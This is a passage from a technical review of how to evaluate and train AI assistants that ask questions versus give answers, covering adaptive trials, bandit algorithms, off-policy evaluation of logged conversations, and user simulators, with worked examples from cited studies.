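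Training such a model would require past conversations with people who were later tested. If the assistant in those conversations only gave answers and never asked questions, the model might learn that people who like a reply later do well on the test, and it would then penalise questions as the ratings did. Researchers have to establish separately whether an early measurement can stand in for a later one.

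In *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, Lee and Kosorok (2026) instead use an algorithm to decide whose outcomes to spend money measuring, after everyone gets the early measurement. It favours cases where competing policies would have acted differently and where the early measurement leaves the outcome uncertain. Suppose a model predicts from a woman's rating that she will score 13 on the test, her real score would be 15, and the algorithm gives her a one-in-four chance of being invited to take it. If she isn't invited, the algorithm records 13. If she is, it adds four times the 2-point error to the prediction and records 21. Her expected recorded value is ¼ × 21 + ¾ × 13 = 15, which is her real score. Poor predictions therefore make the learning noisier but don't bias it towards the wrong goal.

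This method reduces the cost of testing but not the delay, since it assumes that each test result arrives before the next choice. When the test comes a week later, the simplest solution is probably to work in batches, keeping the probabilities fixed for everyone who arrives in a given week and updating them once those people's scores are in.

### Why ordinary averages mislead

Even with the right reward, adaptive assignment distorts the averages. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a trial of two equally good arms. The trial assigns the first half of its participants by coin flip, then assigns 90 per cent of the rest to whichever arm is ahead.

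Suppose the true average test score is 12 whether the assistant asks questions or gives answers, and the trial has 400 people. By luck, the first 100 people who get questions average 11 and the first 100 who get answers average 13. The trial then gives answers to 180 more people and questions to 20 more, and the new people in both arms average 12. The final average is 12.4 for answers and 11.2 for questions. The 180 new people bring the answer average most of the way back to 12, but 20 people are too few to do the same for questions. Since an arm with unlucky early scores always gets less new data than one with lucky early scores, each arm's final score is too low on average over many repetitions of the trial.

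Williams and colleagues used simulations to measure how much less reliable Thompson sampling makes statistical tests. When two arms were equally good, a standard test wrongly reported a difference in up to 13 per cent of trials that used Thompson sampling, instead of the intended 5 per cent. When the success rates were 45 and 55 per cent, the test detected the difference in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 80 per cent under equal randomisation. A corrected test, which calculates what differences Thompson sampling produces by chance alone, reduced the false positive rate to 5 per cent but detected the real difference in only 17 per cent of trials.

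### Floors and weights

The most direct remedy is a *probability floor*, a minimum chance of being assigned to each arm. If the rating-driven trial above had kept the chance of a question at 10 per cent or higher, about 116 people would have received one, rather than 25. Its estimate of the effect on test scores would have been as precise as that of a balanced trial of 410 people, rather than one of 98.

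Weighting each person by one over the probability of the arm they got, as in a micro-randomised trial, removes the bias that a floor leaves in the averages. However, a person who got a question when the chance was 4 per cent counts 25 times, so a few people can dominate the result. The number of such people depends on early luck, and the estimates no longer follow the bell curve that ordinary confidence intervals assume.

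Hadad and colleagues fix this in two steps. They first compute a score for each person i and each arm a:

Γᵢ(a) = m̂ᵢ(a) + (1{Aᵢ = a} / eᵢ(a)) × (Yᵢ − m̂ᵢ(a)).

Here m̂ᵢ(a) is a prediction of the outcome under arm a, based only on earlier people, and eᵢ(a) is the probability of that arm when person i arrived. The term 1{Aᵢ = a} equals 1 if she got arm a and 0 otherwise, so if she got the other arm, her score is just the prediction. If she got arm a, the formula adds the prediction's error, scaled up as in Lee and Kosorok's method. Statisticians call such scores *doubly robust* because in general they are right on average if either the prediction or the probabilities are correct, and in a trial the probabilities are known.

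They then take a weighted average of the scores,

Q̂(a) = Σ hᵢ Γᵢ(a) / Σ hᵢ, with hᵢ = √eᵢ(a).

The variance of a score is roughly proportional to 1/eᵢ(a), and weighting by hᵢ multiplies it by hᵢ² = eᵢ(a). The two factors cancel, so each person adds about the same variance whether the algorithm was assigning many people to the arm at the time or almost none. The total variance no longer depends on chance early results, and the usual confidence interval works again in large trials. The person who would have counted 25 times now counts 25 × √0.04 = 5 times.

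In simulations by Hadad and colleagues, these intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, even when a clearly inferior arm had only around 50 of 100,000 observations. The method requires the probabilities to shrink slowly enough, which a floor guarantees. Hadad and colleagues also give a more complicated set of weights that produces narrower intervals.

*Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2021) extends the square-root idea to regressions, such as one that uses the reply people got and their pretest score to predict whether they pass the test. To get each person's weight, divide a fixed reference probability, such as 0.5, by the actual probability that they would get the reply they got, then take the square root. Researchers can ask more detailed questions this way than by comparing averages, but the regression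 model has to be correct.

Both methods assume that each choice concerns a new case from a stable population. That assumption is reasonable for a trial that picks one assistant per person, but not for an algorithm that adapts at every turn of one conversation, because earlier turns affect later ones.

### Bandits combined with language models

Song, Hofer and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, tested whether a bandit and a language model work better together than either does alone. Of the 93 people who enrolled in the 30-day study, 54 took part actively. On each of 28 days, participants answered questions on topics such as their confidence about exercising and wrote a few words about their day. Each day, the researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of five models, which sent a message encouraging them to walk. The messages were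 of four types: tracking one's own activity, the benefits of exercise, the downsides of inactivity, and comparison with other people. The bandit's reward was the participant's rating, from 1 to 5, of how acceptable the message was.

| Who chose the type | Who wrote the text | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Fixed template | 181 | 2.62 |
| Bandit | Fixed template | 191 | 2.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 188 | 3.79 |
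| GPT-4 Turbo, with recent history | GPT-4 Turbo | 198 | 3.89 |
| Bandit | GPT-4 Turbo | 183 | 3.79 |

Messages written by the language model scored about a point higher than templates. The bandit made no detectable difference. With templates, it did about as well as choosing at random, and with generated text, it did about as well as letting the language model choose. Song and colleagues argue that combining the bandit with the language model is still worthwhile because its choices are easier to inspect and it uses less text per request. They also acknowledge that the templates were much shorter than the generated messages, so people may have been rating length and detail instead of personalisation.

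The ratings also don't show that anyone walked more, and Song and colleagues did not report step counts. They gave a motivation questionnaire at the start and end, but could match the answers of only 28 people. These people agreed slightly more at the end that exercise is a waste of time (up 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 4), but neither this change nor the others were significant after correcting for the number of questions. The second questionnaire also fell in an exam month. Even a clear change would have been hard to interpret, because everyone got a mixture of all five models. Daily randomisation works well for comparing daily ratings, but measuring the models' effects over a month requires groups that each stay with one model.

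*Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a tutoring trial. Dutch high school students were randomly assigned either to a tutor with fixed instructions or to one whose instructions an algorithm chose from 20 options, such as acting as a supportive coach or asking the student to teach the tutor. A language model judge rated each conversation on 14 features, such as whether the student showed understanding, and the algorithm used this rating as its reward. In simulations, the algorithm had outscored the fixed instructions, 0.694 to 0.647, but in 656 real conversations with 359 students, it scored 0.565 and the fixed instructions scored 0.569.

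Students went on to a practice exercise after 19.1 per cent of conversations when the algorithm used its top-ranked instructions and 19.6 per cent with the fixed ones. When it drew at random from its probabilities, the figure was 28.1 per cent, but the difference could be due to chance. Among all conversations, the algorithm made no significant difference to length (p = 0.63). Chang and colleagues report that it shortened conversations of at least five turns by about three turns, but selecting by length undoes the randomisation, because the tutor affects how long a conversation lasts. Too few students did the exercises to show whether either tutor taught them more.

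### When adapting is worth it

The main argument for adapting is that fewer people get the worse treatment. In the simulated case of Williams and colleagues, with success rates of 45 and 55 per cent, a balanced trial needs about 780 people for 80 per cent power, and half of them succeed on average. If all of them had got the better treatment, 39 more would have succeeded, which is the most any algorithm could gain. If the result will shape millions of later conversations, 39 successes don't justify a much higher risk of missing the difference. Adapting is easier to justify if the trial covers nearly everyone who will ever be affected, such as the students on one course. But it protects people only from treatments that do worse on whatever the reward measures, and in the starved-arm example it gave almost everyone the worse treatment.

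Adapting is more attractive when there are many variants, because equal randomisation keeps assigning people to variants that have already done badly. But each variant still needs enough people for the algorithm to learn anything. Schmucker and colleagues cite an earlier tutoring experiment that averaged 6.5 observations per variant, in which a bandit did only slightly better than chance. Choosing help to suit each student needs even more data. Among roughly 7,500 types of help on CK-12, they found only three where personalising significantly improved second attempts and one where it improved ability.

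Fixed randomisation also makes it easier to answer questions that nobody thought to ask at the start. Zhang, Janson and Murphy give the example of an advertising trial that rewards clicks, where the advertiser later wants to know which advertisement led people to spend money. A researcher who decides after a trial to look at calibration or persistence is in the same position. Equal groups make that analysis as precise as the sample allows, whereas after a bandit trial its precision depends on how many people the algorithm assigned to each arm.

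CK-12 avoided much of the conflict by doing the two things in separate phases. In the first, it chose help at random for several months, and Schmucker and colleagues used the data to pick the best help for each question. In the second, they randomly assigned over 166,000 new practice sessions to either the help they had picked or random help. In biology, students reached the target of ten correct answers in 71.2 per cent of sessions with the picked help, compared with 67.6 per cent with random help. Because the probabilities stayed fixed within each phase, this comparison needed no special weights.

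## What logged conversations can show

Most conversations with AI assistants take place outside any trial. The companies that run the assistants keep records of these conversations, and using them would be far cheaper than recruiting thousands of people. To tell whether an intervention improved people's reasoning, though, an analyst needs a measure of how they reasoned later and some reason to think that people who got different interventions were otherwise alike, and few logs provide either.

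### Thinking aloud and playing well later

In their board-game studies, Li and colleagues did measure how people played later without the AI. In an exploratory study, 139 people played out a Connect Four position with GPT-5.5 as a coach, then another position alone. In a second study, 111 people had to send the coach at least five messages during a game of Othello, then played two more positions alone. The outcome was the average number of the 64 discs they held at the end of the two unaided games. The correlation of 0.36 between thinking aloud and unaided play comes from this study. People who asked for the next move more often did worse alone (a correlation of −0.22).

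During the coached game, requests for the next move were associated with more discs (0.38), but people who did well with the coach tended to do worse without it (−0.31). An analyst who only had logs of the coached game would have drawn the opposite conclusion about asking for moves.

Neither correlation shows that a way of talking changed how anyone played. Once Li and colleagues accounted for thinking aloud, the link between requests and later play was no longer distinguishable from zero. The link between thinking aloud and later play remained after they adjusted for three measures taken before the coach appeared: whether the first move was right, the person's confidence in it, and their self-rated skill. But among 100 people who played all three positions without a coach, none of these measures predicted later play, so adjusting for them could hardly have removed a difference in ability.

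The coach's messages showed a similar pattern. Describing the position was associated with better later play (0.23), and naming the best move was associated with worse later play (−0.24). The replay experiment, in which the researchers rewrote single messages from participants, gives a reason to doubt that an assistant should therefore describe the position rather than name the best move. When they turned a question about a possible move into a request for the next move, the share of replies that named the best move rose from 46 to 94 per cent. When they turned a question about what to do next into one about the move just played, the share that described the position rose from 16 to 94 per cent. What people ask for therefore largely determines what the coach does, and people who ask for different things may also differ in how well they later play.

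The replay shows an effect only on the assistant's next reply, because nobody continued after the rewritten messages. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026), an analysis of logs from an introductory AI course, makes the same distinction between changing the help students get and improving what they learn.

### Variation that nobody designed

Events outside a study sometimes create nearly comparable groups. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the format of maths problems on ALEKS, an online learning platform. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but a problem that requires reading a graph and moving points on it is much harder to give to a chatbot. If students began to use AI for their homework, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative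 to the time they spent on graph problems.

Over the eleven quarters after the release, college students' time on word problems fell by 26.9 per cent relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3 per cent for high school students and 9 per cent for middle school students, and there was no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. Comparing the two kinds of problem within the same quarter removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally, such as a weaker intake of students. In a separate set of college placement tests, response times on word problems fell by 11.6 per cent on unsupervised tests but did not change on supervised ones.

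The researchers measured learning with questions that the placement test had picked at random. Under supervision, students' odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. A student who used to get 60 per cent right would then get about 53 per cent. Without supervision, the odds rose by 85 per cent.

This is good evidence that many students use AI when unsupervised, but weaker evidence that doing so reduced their knowledge. The estimated 25 per cent fall is based on 6,698 answers, with a confidence interval from 2 to 44 per cent. The study times and test answers come from different groups of students, and neither dataset records who used AI. The test answers begin only in mid-2020, so the period before ChatGPT consists largely of pandemic schooling. If recovery from the pandemic affected word problems and graph problems differently, it would distort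 the comparison. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Because the data contain no conversations, even a perfect version of this study could estimate only the effect of having AI available, not whether an assistant that asks for reasons does less harm than one that gives answers.

*Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) is an early attempt to get causal estimates from conversations themselves. They studied 4,861 volunteer counsellors at Crisis Text Line, an American service that people in distress can text. The service wanted to use how counsellors usually write to decide which of them should take more conversations. The outcomes were whether the person rated the conversation helpful and whether it came to a proper close instead of the person going silent.

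A simple comparison of counsellors goes wrong because counsellors who work at different times meet different people. A counsellor's messages also depend on the client, so a cheerful counsellor may only have had an easy conversation. Zhang and colleagues addressed the first problem by comparing counsellors only within the same shift, where the service assigns conversations more or less at random. They addressed the second by measuring each counsellor's habits in half of their conversations and the outcomes in the other half, so that one easy client could not produce both the cheerful messages and the good outcome.

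Several apparent effects shrank on closer analysis. Conversations that closed properly averaged 28.4 messages and the others 20, and counsellors with longer conversations seemed much better at reaching a close. Most of that link disappeared when the researchers measured length and closure in separate conversations, because a person who stops replying leaves a conversation both short and unclosed. The remaining link was not significant within shifts. A positive tone also mostly reflected easier conversations. Writing longer messages and echoing the person's words were still associated with better ratings, although only 29 per cent of conversations were rated.

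These estimates are about the effect of which counsellor a person gets. They don't show that a counsellor who started writing longer messages would get better ratings, because counsellors who write more may also be more patient. A company that routes users at random among several versions of its assistant could make the same kind of comparison. But a company with only three versions could not separate the effect of asking from everything else that differs among them, whereas Crisis Text Line had thousands of counsellors with different habits.

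### Reweighting old conversations

If the old assistant chose its interventions partly at random, an analyst can use its logged conversations to estimate how a new policy would perform. This is called *off-policy evaluation*. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) distinguishes between reweighting the data, predicting the outcome with a model, and combining the two.

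Write π₀ for the old policy and π for the new one. *Importance weighting* counts each conversation more if the new policy would have been likelier to produce it, and less if not. With n conversations of T turns each, the estimated average test score under the new policy is

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢYᵢ, with wᵢ = Πₜ π(Aᵢₜ | Hᵢₜ) / π₀(Aᵢₜ | Hᵢₜ).

The Π multiplies the ratios for all the turns. The person's messages don't appear in the weight, because the new policy changes only how the assistant responds to a given history.

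For example, an assistant might make only one choice in each conversation, between asking the person for reasons and giving an answer. The old assistant asked for reasons half the time, and the developer wants to know what the average test score would be if it asked 80 per cent of the time. In 100 logged conversations, the 50 people who were asked for reasons later averaged 14 on the test, and the 50 who got an answer averaged 12. Each conversation with a question gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each with an answer gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the estimated average is (50 × 1.6 × 14 + 50 × 0.4 × 12)/100 = 13.6.

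The simple formula can give absurd results in small samples. If the coin had happened to produce 60 questions and 40 answers with the same averages, the estimate would have been 15.4, higher than the average of either group. The weights add up to 112 in that case, though there are only 100 people. The *self-normalised* form divides by the sum of the weights instead of n,

V̂ = Σᵢ wᵢYᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ,

and gives 13.7. As *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) notes, this introduces some bias but often reduces the variance.

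A *per-decision* form helps when results arrive during the conversation. Suppose the goal is the total quality of the person's messages, where Qₜ is the quality of the message that follows turn t. The assistant's later choices can't affect that message, so its weight needs only the ratios up to turn t:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ wᵢ,₁:ₜ Qᵢₜ.

Here wᵢ,₁:ₜ is the product of the first t ratios, so early messages get steadier weights. The weight for the test a week later is no steadier, because it is still the product of all the ratios, as the test comes after every choice.

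### Predicting scores, and correcting the predictions

The *direct method* uses no weights. The analyst fits a model q̂(h, a) that predicts the later test score from the history h and the assistant's choice a, then averages its predictions over the choices the new policy would make:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | Hᵢ) q̂(Hᵢ, a).

When a conversation has several turns, the analyst starts with the last one. The model for that turn predicts the test score, and averaging its predictions over the new policy's choices gives v̂(h), the expected score given history h. The model for the previous turn then predicts that value, and so on back to the first turn. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a simpler version that fits the model directly to the final outcomes of logged conversations. This model predicts only what a given reply would lead to if the old policy chose all the later replies.

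The direct method uses every conversation, but its estimates are only as accurate as its model. Suppose that questions raise careful users' scores by 3 points and lower hurried users' scores by 2, and that the old assistant asked only careful users. A model fitted to this log may well predict a gain of 3 points for everybody, and the error would not show up in the data because the log contains no hurried users who were asked questions.

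The doubly robust estimator corrects these predictions with weights, as analysts do in adaptive trials. For one turn it is

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ { Σₐ π(a | Hᵢ) q̂(Hᵢ, a) + wᵢ [Yᵢ − q̂(Hᵢ, Aᵢ)] }.

In the log with 50 questions and 50 answers, suppose the model wrongly predicts 13 for people who get a question and rightly predicts 12 for the others. The direct method gives 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 12 = 12.8. The correction adds 50 × 1.6 × 1/100 = 0.8, which brings the estimate back to 13.6. For T turns, the estimator makes one correction per turn:

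V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ { v̂₁(Hᵢ₁) + Σₜ wᵢ,₁:ₜ [v̂ₜ₊₁(Hᵢ,ₜ₊₁) − q̂ₜ(Hᵢₜ, Aᵢₜ)] },

where the real test score Yᵢ takes the place of v̂ after the last turn. If the predictions and the propensities are both wrong, the name offers no protection.

### What the log must satisfy

Importance weighting requires the old policy's propensities. If the assistant asked a question 10 per cent of the time but the analyst assumes 5 per cent, each question gets twice the weight it should.

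All three methods also need *overlap*, meaning that the old policy must sometimes have done whatever the new one would do in the same situation. Logs from ordinary assistants often lack it, because assistants mostly do what people request. In the replay experiment, Li and colleagues' coach named the best move in 94 per cent of its replies to direct requests. An analyst studying the effect of withholding the best move after such requests would have to rely on the other 6 per cent.

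Finally, the log must contain everything that influences both the assistant's choice and the later score. Medical records often don't meet this requirement, because doctors act on things they see but don't write down. A new treatment rule can then look better only because it resembles what doctors did for healthier patients. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, is named after this danger. An assistant is easier to study than a doctor in this respect, provided the log contains all the text it received. But this advantage applies only to the assistant's choices, because what the person does, such as thinking aloud, depends on traits that no log records.

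### How ten turns use up the data

Suppose the old assistant flipped a fair coin at each of ten turns to decide whether to ask for reasons or answer. The developer has 10,000 of these conversations, all with later test scores, and wants to evaluate a fixed rule, such as asking for reasons whenever the last message contains a claim without one and answering otherwise. Ten flips can produce 1,024 equally likely sequences, so only about ten conversations match the rule at every turn. Each of these gets a weight of 1,024, and the rest get zero. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) describes the same loss of usable cases in hospital data when a new treatment policy is deterministic.

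On a 20-question test where scores have a standard deviation of 4, the 95 per cent confidence interval from ten conversations extends at least 2.5 points either side of the estimate. A change at a single turn is much easier to evaluate. If the new policy always asks at turn three and still flips the coin at the other turns, half the conversations match it, and the interval from those 5,000 extends only about 0.1 points either side. The developer would need about 5.1 million conversations to get 5,000 that match the ten-turn plan.

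Analysts summarise this loss with the *effective sample size*,

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²,

which is the number of equally weighted conversations that would carry about as much information. The table gives its expected value for policies that ask with some fixed probability at each of the ten turns, when the old assistant asked half the time.

| New policy's chance of asking at each turn | Effective number, out of 10,000 |
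|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 |
| 60% | 6,756 |
| 70% | 2,267 |
| 80% | 462 |
| 90% | 71 |
| 100% | 10 |

The log can thus be used to evaluate small changes made at every turn, but not large ones. For this reason, *Efficient Evaluation of Natural Stochastic Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recommends evaluating policies defined as slight deviations from the old one. The number of turns at which the two policies differ matters more than the total number of turns. A plan that fixes the choice at three turns and leaves the other seven to the coin matches one conversation in eight.

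More sophisticated weighting does not remove the problem. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the error of the per-decision form can double with each added turn, and that the self-normalised form can also need exponentially more data. The doubly robust estimator uses the same products of ratios, so its corrections also become noisy over many turns. The direct method does not use these ratios, but with ten matching conversations its estimate comes almost entirely from the model.

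The loss of effective sample size is just as severe in practice. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) evaluated a language model's treatment choices on the records of 500 patients with sepsis. The effective sample size was 2.1, and one patient carried 63 per cent of the total weight. In the stroke study, 44,894 patients gave an effective sample size of 94.

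### Why free text makes it worse

The examples so far gave the assistant two options per turn. A language model can produce an astronomical number of replies, each written one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a single reply behaves like a conversation with hundreds of turns. Suppose a new model gives each token of an old reply a probability just 5 per cent lower than the old model did. For a reply of 100 tokens, the ratio of the new probability to the old is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 1/170. For 300 tokens, it is about one in five million. Nearly all the logged replies then get almost no weight, and the estimate depends on whether the log contains one of the rare replies with an enormous weight.

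The probabilities are also hard to get. Companies that sell access to a model often don't reveal them, and recomputing them is unreliable. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) fed logged replies back into a model to get each token's probability. Even for a copy of the old policy, where every weight should have been 1, the effective sample size was only 26 per cent of the real one. In the same benchmark, importance weighting ranked pairs of chat policies about as well as guessing.

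One response is to treat the choice as "ask" or "answer" and ignore the exact wording. The weights then need only the probability of asking, which a developer can set. Researchers can use the log to estimate what would happen if the same model, with the same instructions for writing a question, asked more or less often, but not what a new model's questions would do if they differ from those in the log.

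A customer-support bot at Microsoft has worked this way. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the bot decided whether to offer a solution at once, ask a yes-or-no question, list possible meanings, or give up. Its questions were meant to find out what the customer wanted, not to make the customer think, and its main outcome was whether the customer said the problem was solved. But the choice has the same form as the letter-writer's, and the company used the logs to improve the bot's policy. The company treated each choice as the only one and the rest of the conversation as outside the bot's control, so the horizon problem didn't arise.

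Another response is to compare replies by meaning instead of by probability. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, assume that a developer has old replies with human ratings and new replies without any. Small language models predict a rating for every reply. The estimate is the average prediction for the new replies, plus a correction based on how wrong the predictions were for the old ones:

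V̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ ĝ(new reply j) + Σᵢ wᵢ [gᵢ − ĝ(old reply i)].

Here ĝ is the predicted rating and gᵢ is the human one. The formula has the same form as the doubly robust estimator, but it calculates the weights differently. A program turns each prompt and reply into a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. It then weights the old replies to minimise the total distance between the old and new replies. This is an *optimal transport* problem, like finding how to move a pile of earth into a new shape with the least work. Because the weights are free to vary, the best solution matches each new reply to the nearest old one. If 30 of 1,000 new replies are closest to the same old reply, that old reply gets a weight of 0.03. In practice, Xiang and colleagues smooth the matching to make the calculation stable.

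A test of the method used Chatbot Arena, where people choose between replies from two models. The task was to estimate how often people would prefer GPT-4's reply, using ratings of other models. The method's average error was 4.9 percentage points when it combined the predicted ratings with learned weights, compared with 8.8 for the usual doubly robust estimator and 41.4 for importance weighting. The weights for the last two had to be estimated because the token probabilities weren't available. The method's advantage was less consistent when a crude count of words and phrases replaced the measure of similarity. The doubly robust estimator did better in one of four such tests and tied in another.

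The method relies on overlap in meaning instead of overlap in exact wording, and it also assumes that prediction errors are similar in size for similar texts. That assumption may be reasonable for ratings of a single reply. It is riskier for a person's later reasoning, because a polite question and a sneering one can be close in meaning but have very different effects.

The method also needs samples of what the new policy would produce. A developer can generate a new reply to an old message, but not the person's response to it. Xiang and colleagues' approach therefore fits a change to one reply, after which the old policy continues, and they leave conversations of several turns to future work. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a model to generate the missing turns.

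### A health coach with seven users

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) applied these methods to a working assistant. Seven students discussed data from their phones and watches with a coach built on a language model, and rated 280 of its 350 replies from 1 to 5 stars. The researchers reduced each reply to two choices: whether to use a tool (a web search, a piece of code or an email) and whether to be concise or detailed. They then estimated what would have happened if the coach had always or never used a tool.

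The coach had not recorded any propensities, so the researchers estimated them by training classifiers to predict its choices from the conversation and the user's traits. For tool use, the predicted probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average. Such errors matter a great deal when the true probability is small. If the coach used a tool 20 per cent of the time in some situation and the classifier estimated 10 per cent, the turns where it did would count twice as much as they should.

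Ozolcer and Bae scored the policies in several ways. Their total score combined satisfaction, tool success and a small measure of engagement, and gave tool success more weight for users who were good at finding and using health information (high health literacy). Always using a tool scored highest, at 0.304 (95 per cent interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) for never using one. But the intervals overlap, and the ranking depends on the weights. On the unweighted sum of tool success and engagement, never using a tool scored 0.328, compared with 0.229 for always using one.

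The results also differed greatly among users, which the average does not show. The table gives the estimated change from never to always using a tool, by health literacy and by self-efficacy (people's confidence that they can cope with difficulties). Satisfaction is in standard deviations.

| Users | Tool success and engagement | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| High literacy, high self-efficacy | +0.575 | −0.107 |
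| High literacy, low self-efficacy | +0.595 | +0.525 |
| Low literacy, low self-efficacy | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low literacy, high self-efficacy | −0.315 | −1.436 |

A developer who looked only at the total score would have made the coach use tools all the time, which apparently would have made it much worse for people with low literacy and high self-efficacy. Ozolcer and Bae rightly recommend reporting results for each group. But with only seven people in four groups, at least one group's results describe a single student. The intervals for the total score are also probably too narrow, because they come from resampling the 23 sessions as if they were independent, although the same few students produced all of them.

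Ozolcer and Bae evaluate one turn at a time and say they don't claim to estimate the value of a policy over a whole conversation. A good chart at turn two may change what a user asks at turn five, and the estimates leave out that effect.

Its outcomes don't measure reasoning either. A search counts as a success if it returns a working link that supports the reply, and a rating records whether the student liked the message. A coach could do well on both while the student learned nothing about sleep or exercise. Education research has a similar gap. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) evaluates rules for choosing students' exercises, but its reward is based on the student's immediate response and favours exercises of suitable difficulty. Neither kind of log can show what people could do a week later, however well the analyst chooses the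 weights.

### What a developer should log

The most useful thing to save is the propensity, recorded when the assistant makes its choice. Karampatziakis and colleagues found this easy to get wrong. In the support bot's first design, hand-written rules often overrode the policy's decision, so even when the log recorded what the customer finally saw, the true probability of showing it was much harder to work out. They rebuilt the bot so that the essential rules, such as always connecting a customer who asks for a human, removed options before the random choice, and nothing changed that choice afterwards.

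| What to save at each turn | Why the analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| The probability of each option | The weights divide by it |
| All the text the model received, including instructions and saved notes | The choice may depend on any of it |
| The options that the rules allowed | An option that was never possible leaves no evidence |
| The option drawn and the exact message sent | The model may not have followed the instruction |
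| The version of the model and its instructions | A new version writes different questions |
| Who was invited to the later test, who took it, and their scores | People who skip the test may differ from those who take it |

Many developers can't log a propensity because they never programmed the assistant to choose randomly between asking and answering. If the old model is still available, they can estimate the propensity by running the model on the saved history 100 times and counting the questions. Twenty questions would put it at 20 per cent, give or take 8 points. This method works poorly for rare choices. If the model asks only twice in 100 runs, the right weight for a logged question could be anywhere from about 14 to over 400.

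It is better to randomise deliberately, where the answer matters. The support bot's first system usually chose its top-ranked option and occasionally picked any option at random. Karampatziakis and colleagues calculate that with 20 options and a random pick 10 per cent of the time, the effective sample size can fall to 1 per cent of the log. They then gave plausible alternatives a higher chance than implausible ones, which made the estimates much more precise. For the letter-writer's assistant, this means choosing at random between a question and a draft when both would be reasonable, and not asking for reasons when someone only wants a spelling checked.

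Randomisation can also fail without anyone noticing. The bot based its random choice on the query and a customer identifier, so that customers who repeated a query got the same result. At one point the identifier was blank for a large share of the data, and the estimates from the log stopped matching live test results. Karampatziakis and colleagues now run statistical checks for such faults and recommend keeping this log separate from the ordinary diagnostic log, where another engineer might change a field without knowing what depends on it. They also advise trying any policy that looks good in the log as one arm of an ordinary randomised test before relying on it.

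## Simulated users in place of later human turns

A log records what people wrote after the replies they got, but not what they would have written after different replies. To estimate that, developers increasingly use a *user simulator*, a language model that writes messages in the person's place.

### Rolling the conversation forward

To compare two replies to the letter-writer at turn three, a developer makes two copies of the history and adds a question to one and the finished letter to the other. In each copy, the simulator writes the woman's next message, the assistant replies, and the two models alternate for a few turns. A program then scores the conversation. Both models choose their words partly at random, so the developer repeats this several times and credits each reply with its average:

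V̂(h, m) = (1/K) Σₖ R(h, m, Fₖ).

Here Fₖ is the k-th simulated continuation after history h and message m, and R is the score of the whole conversation. If four continuations after the question score 15, 13, 14 and 14, and four after the letter score 12, 11, 13 and 12, the question gets 14 and the letter gets 12.

The difference of 2 is an estimate of the effect of a message given an exact history. Studies of people can rarely provide such an estimate, but a developer can restart a simulated conversation as often as necessary and give the same simulated woman both replies. The method also avoids importance weighting, which loses data over many turns.

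But this is the effect on the simulator. Running more continuations reduces the noise without making the simulator any more like the woman. If a question raises the simulator's score by 2 points but would not raise hers at all, a million continuations will give an estimate very close to 2 points, when the effect on her is 0.

### An assistant trained to look ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used this method to train an assistant that asks what users want before it answers. They argue that training on ratings of single replies makes assistants answer at once, even when the request is vague. GPT-4o-mini played users with a hidden goal, such as a particular article they wanted to write, and the assistant was a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The score had three parts:

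R = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + judge rating.

Task success compared the final document, code or answer with a reference. The length penalty, weighted by λ, discouraged long conversations, and a language model judged how engaging the conversation was. Looking two turns ahead gave most of the benefit with a reasonable amount of computation.

In one example, a user asked for code to split a text file into words. One reply gave code with steps the user hadn't requested, while another asked what the user needed. A judge rating immediate helpfulness preferred the code. The question scored much higher when the simulation ran two or three turns ahead, because the user's answer led to correct code.

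With simulated users, training raised the share of maths problems solved from 11 to 16.5 per cent. On a separate test, the trained assistant asked for clarification on 53 per cent of ambiguous questions, compared with 15 per cent for GPT-4o. It also asked for clarification on 28 per cent of clear questions, compared with 4 per cent for GPT-4o.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with the trained assistant, the original model, or the original model with instructions to ask questions. Those who used the trained assistant were 17.6 per cent more satisfied than those who used the original model and finished 10.4 per cent sooner. One participant praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of". This is good evidence that training on simulated users can improve an assistant for real ones. But nobody wrote a second document alone, so the study can't show whether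 the questions improved anyone's thinking. The training score would not have rewarded such an improvement either, because it measured the quality of the finished work, whoever produced it, and penalized extra time spent reading and writing.

### Feedback after the consequences

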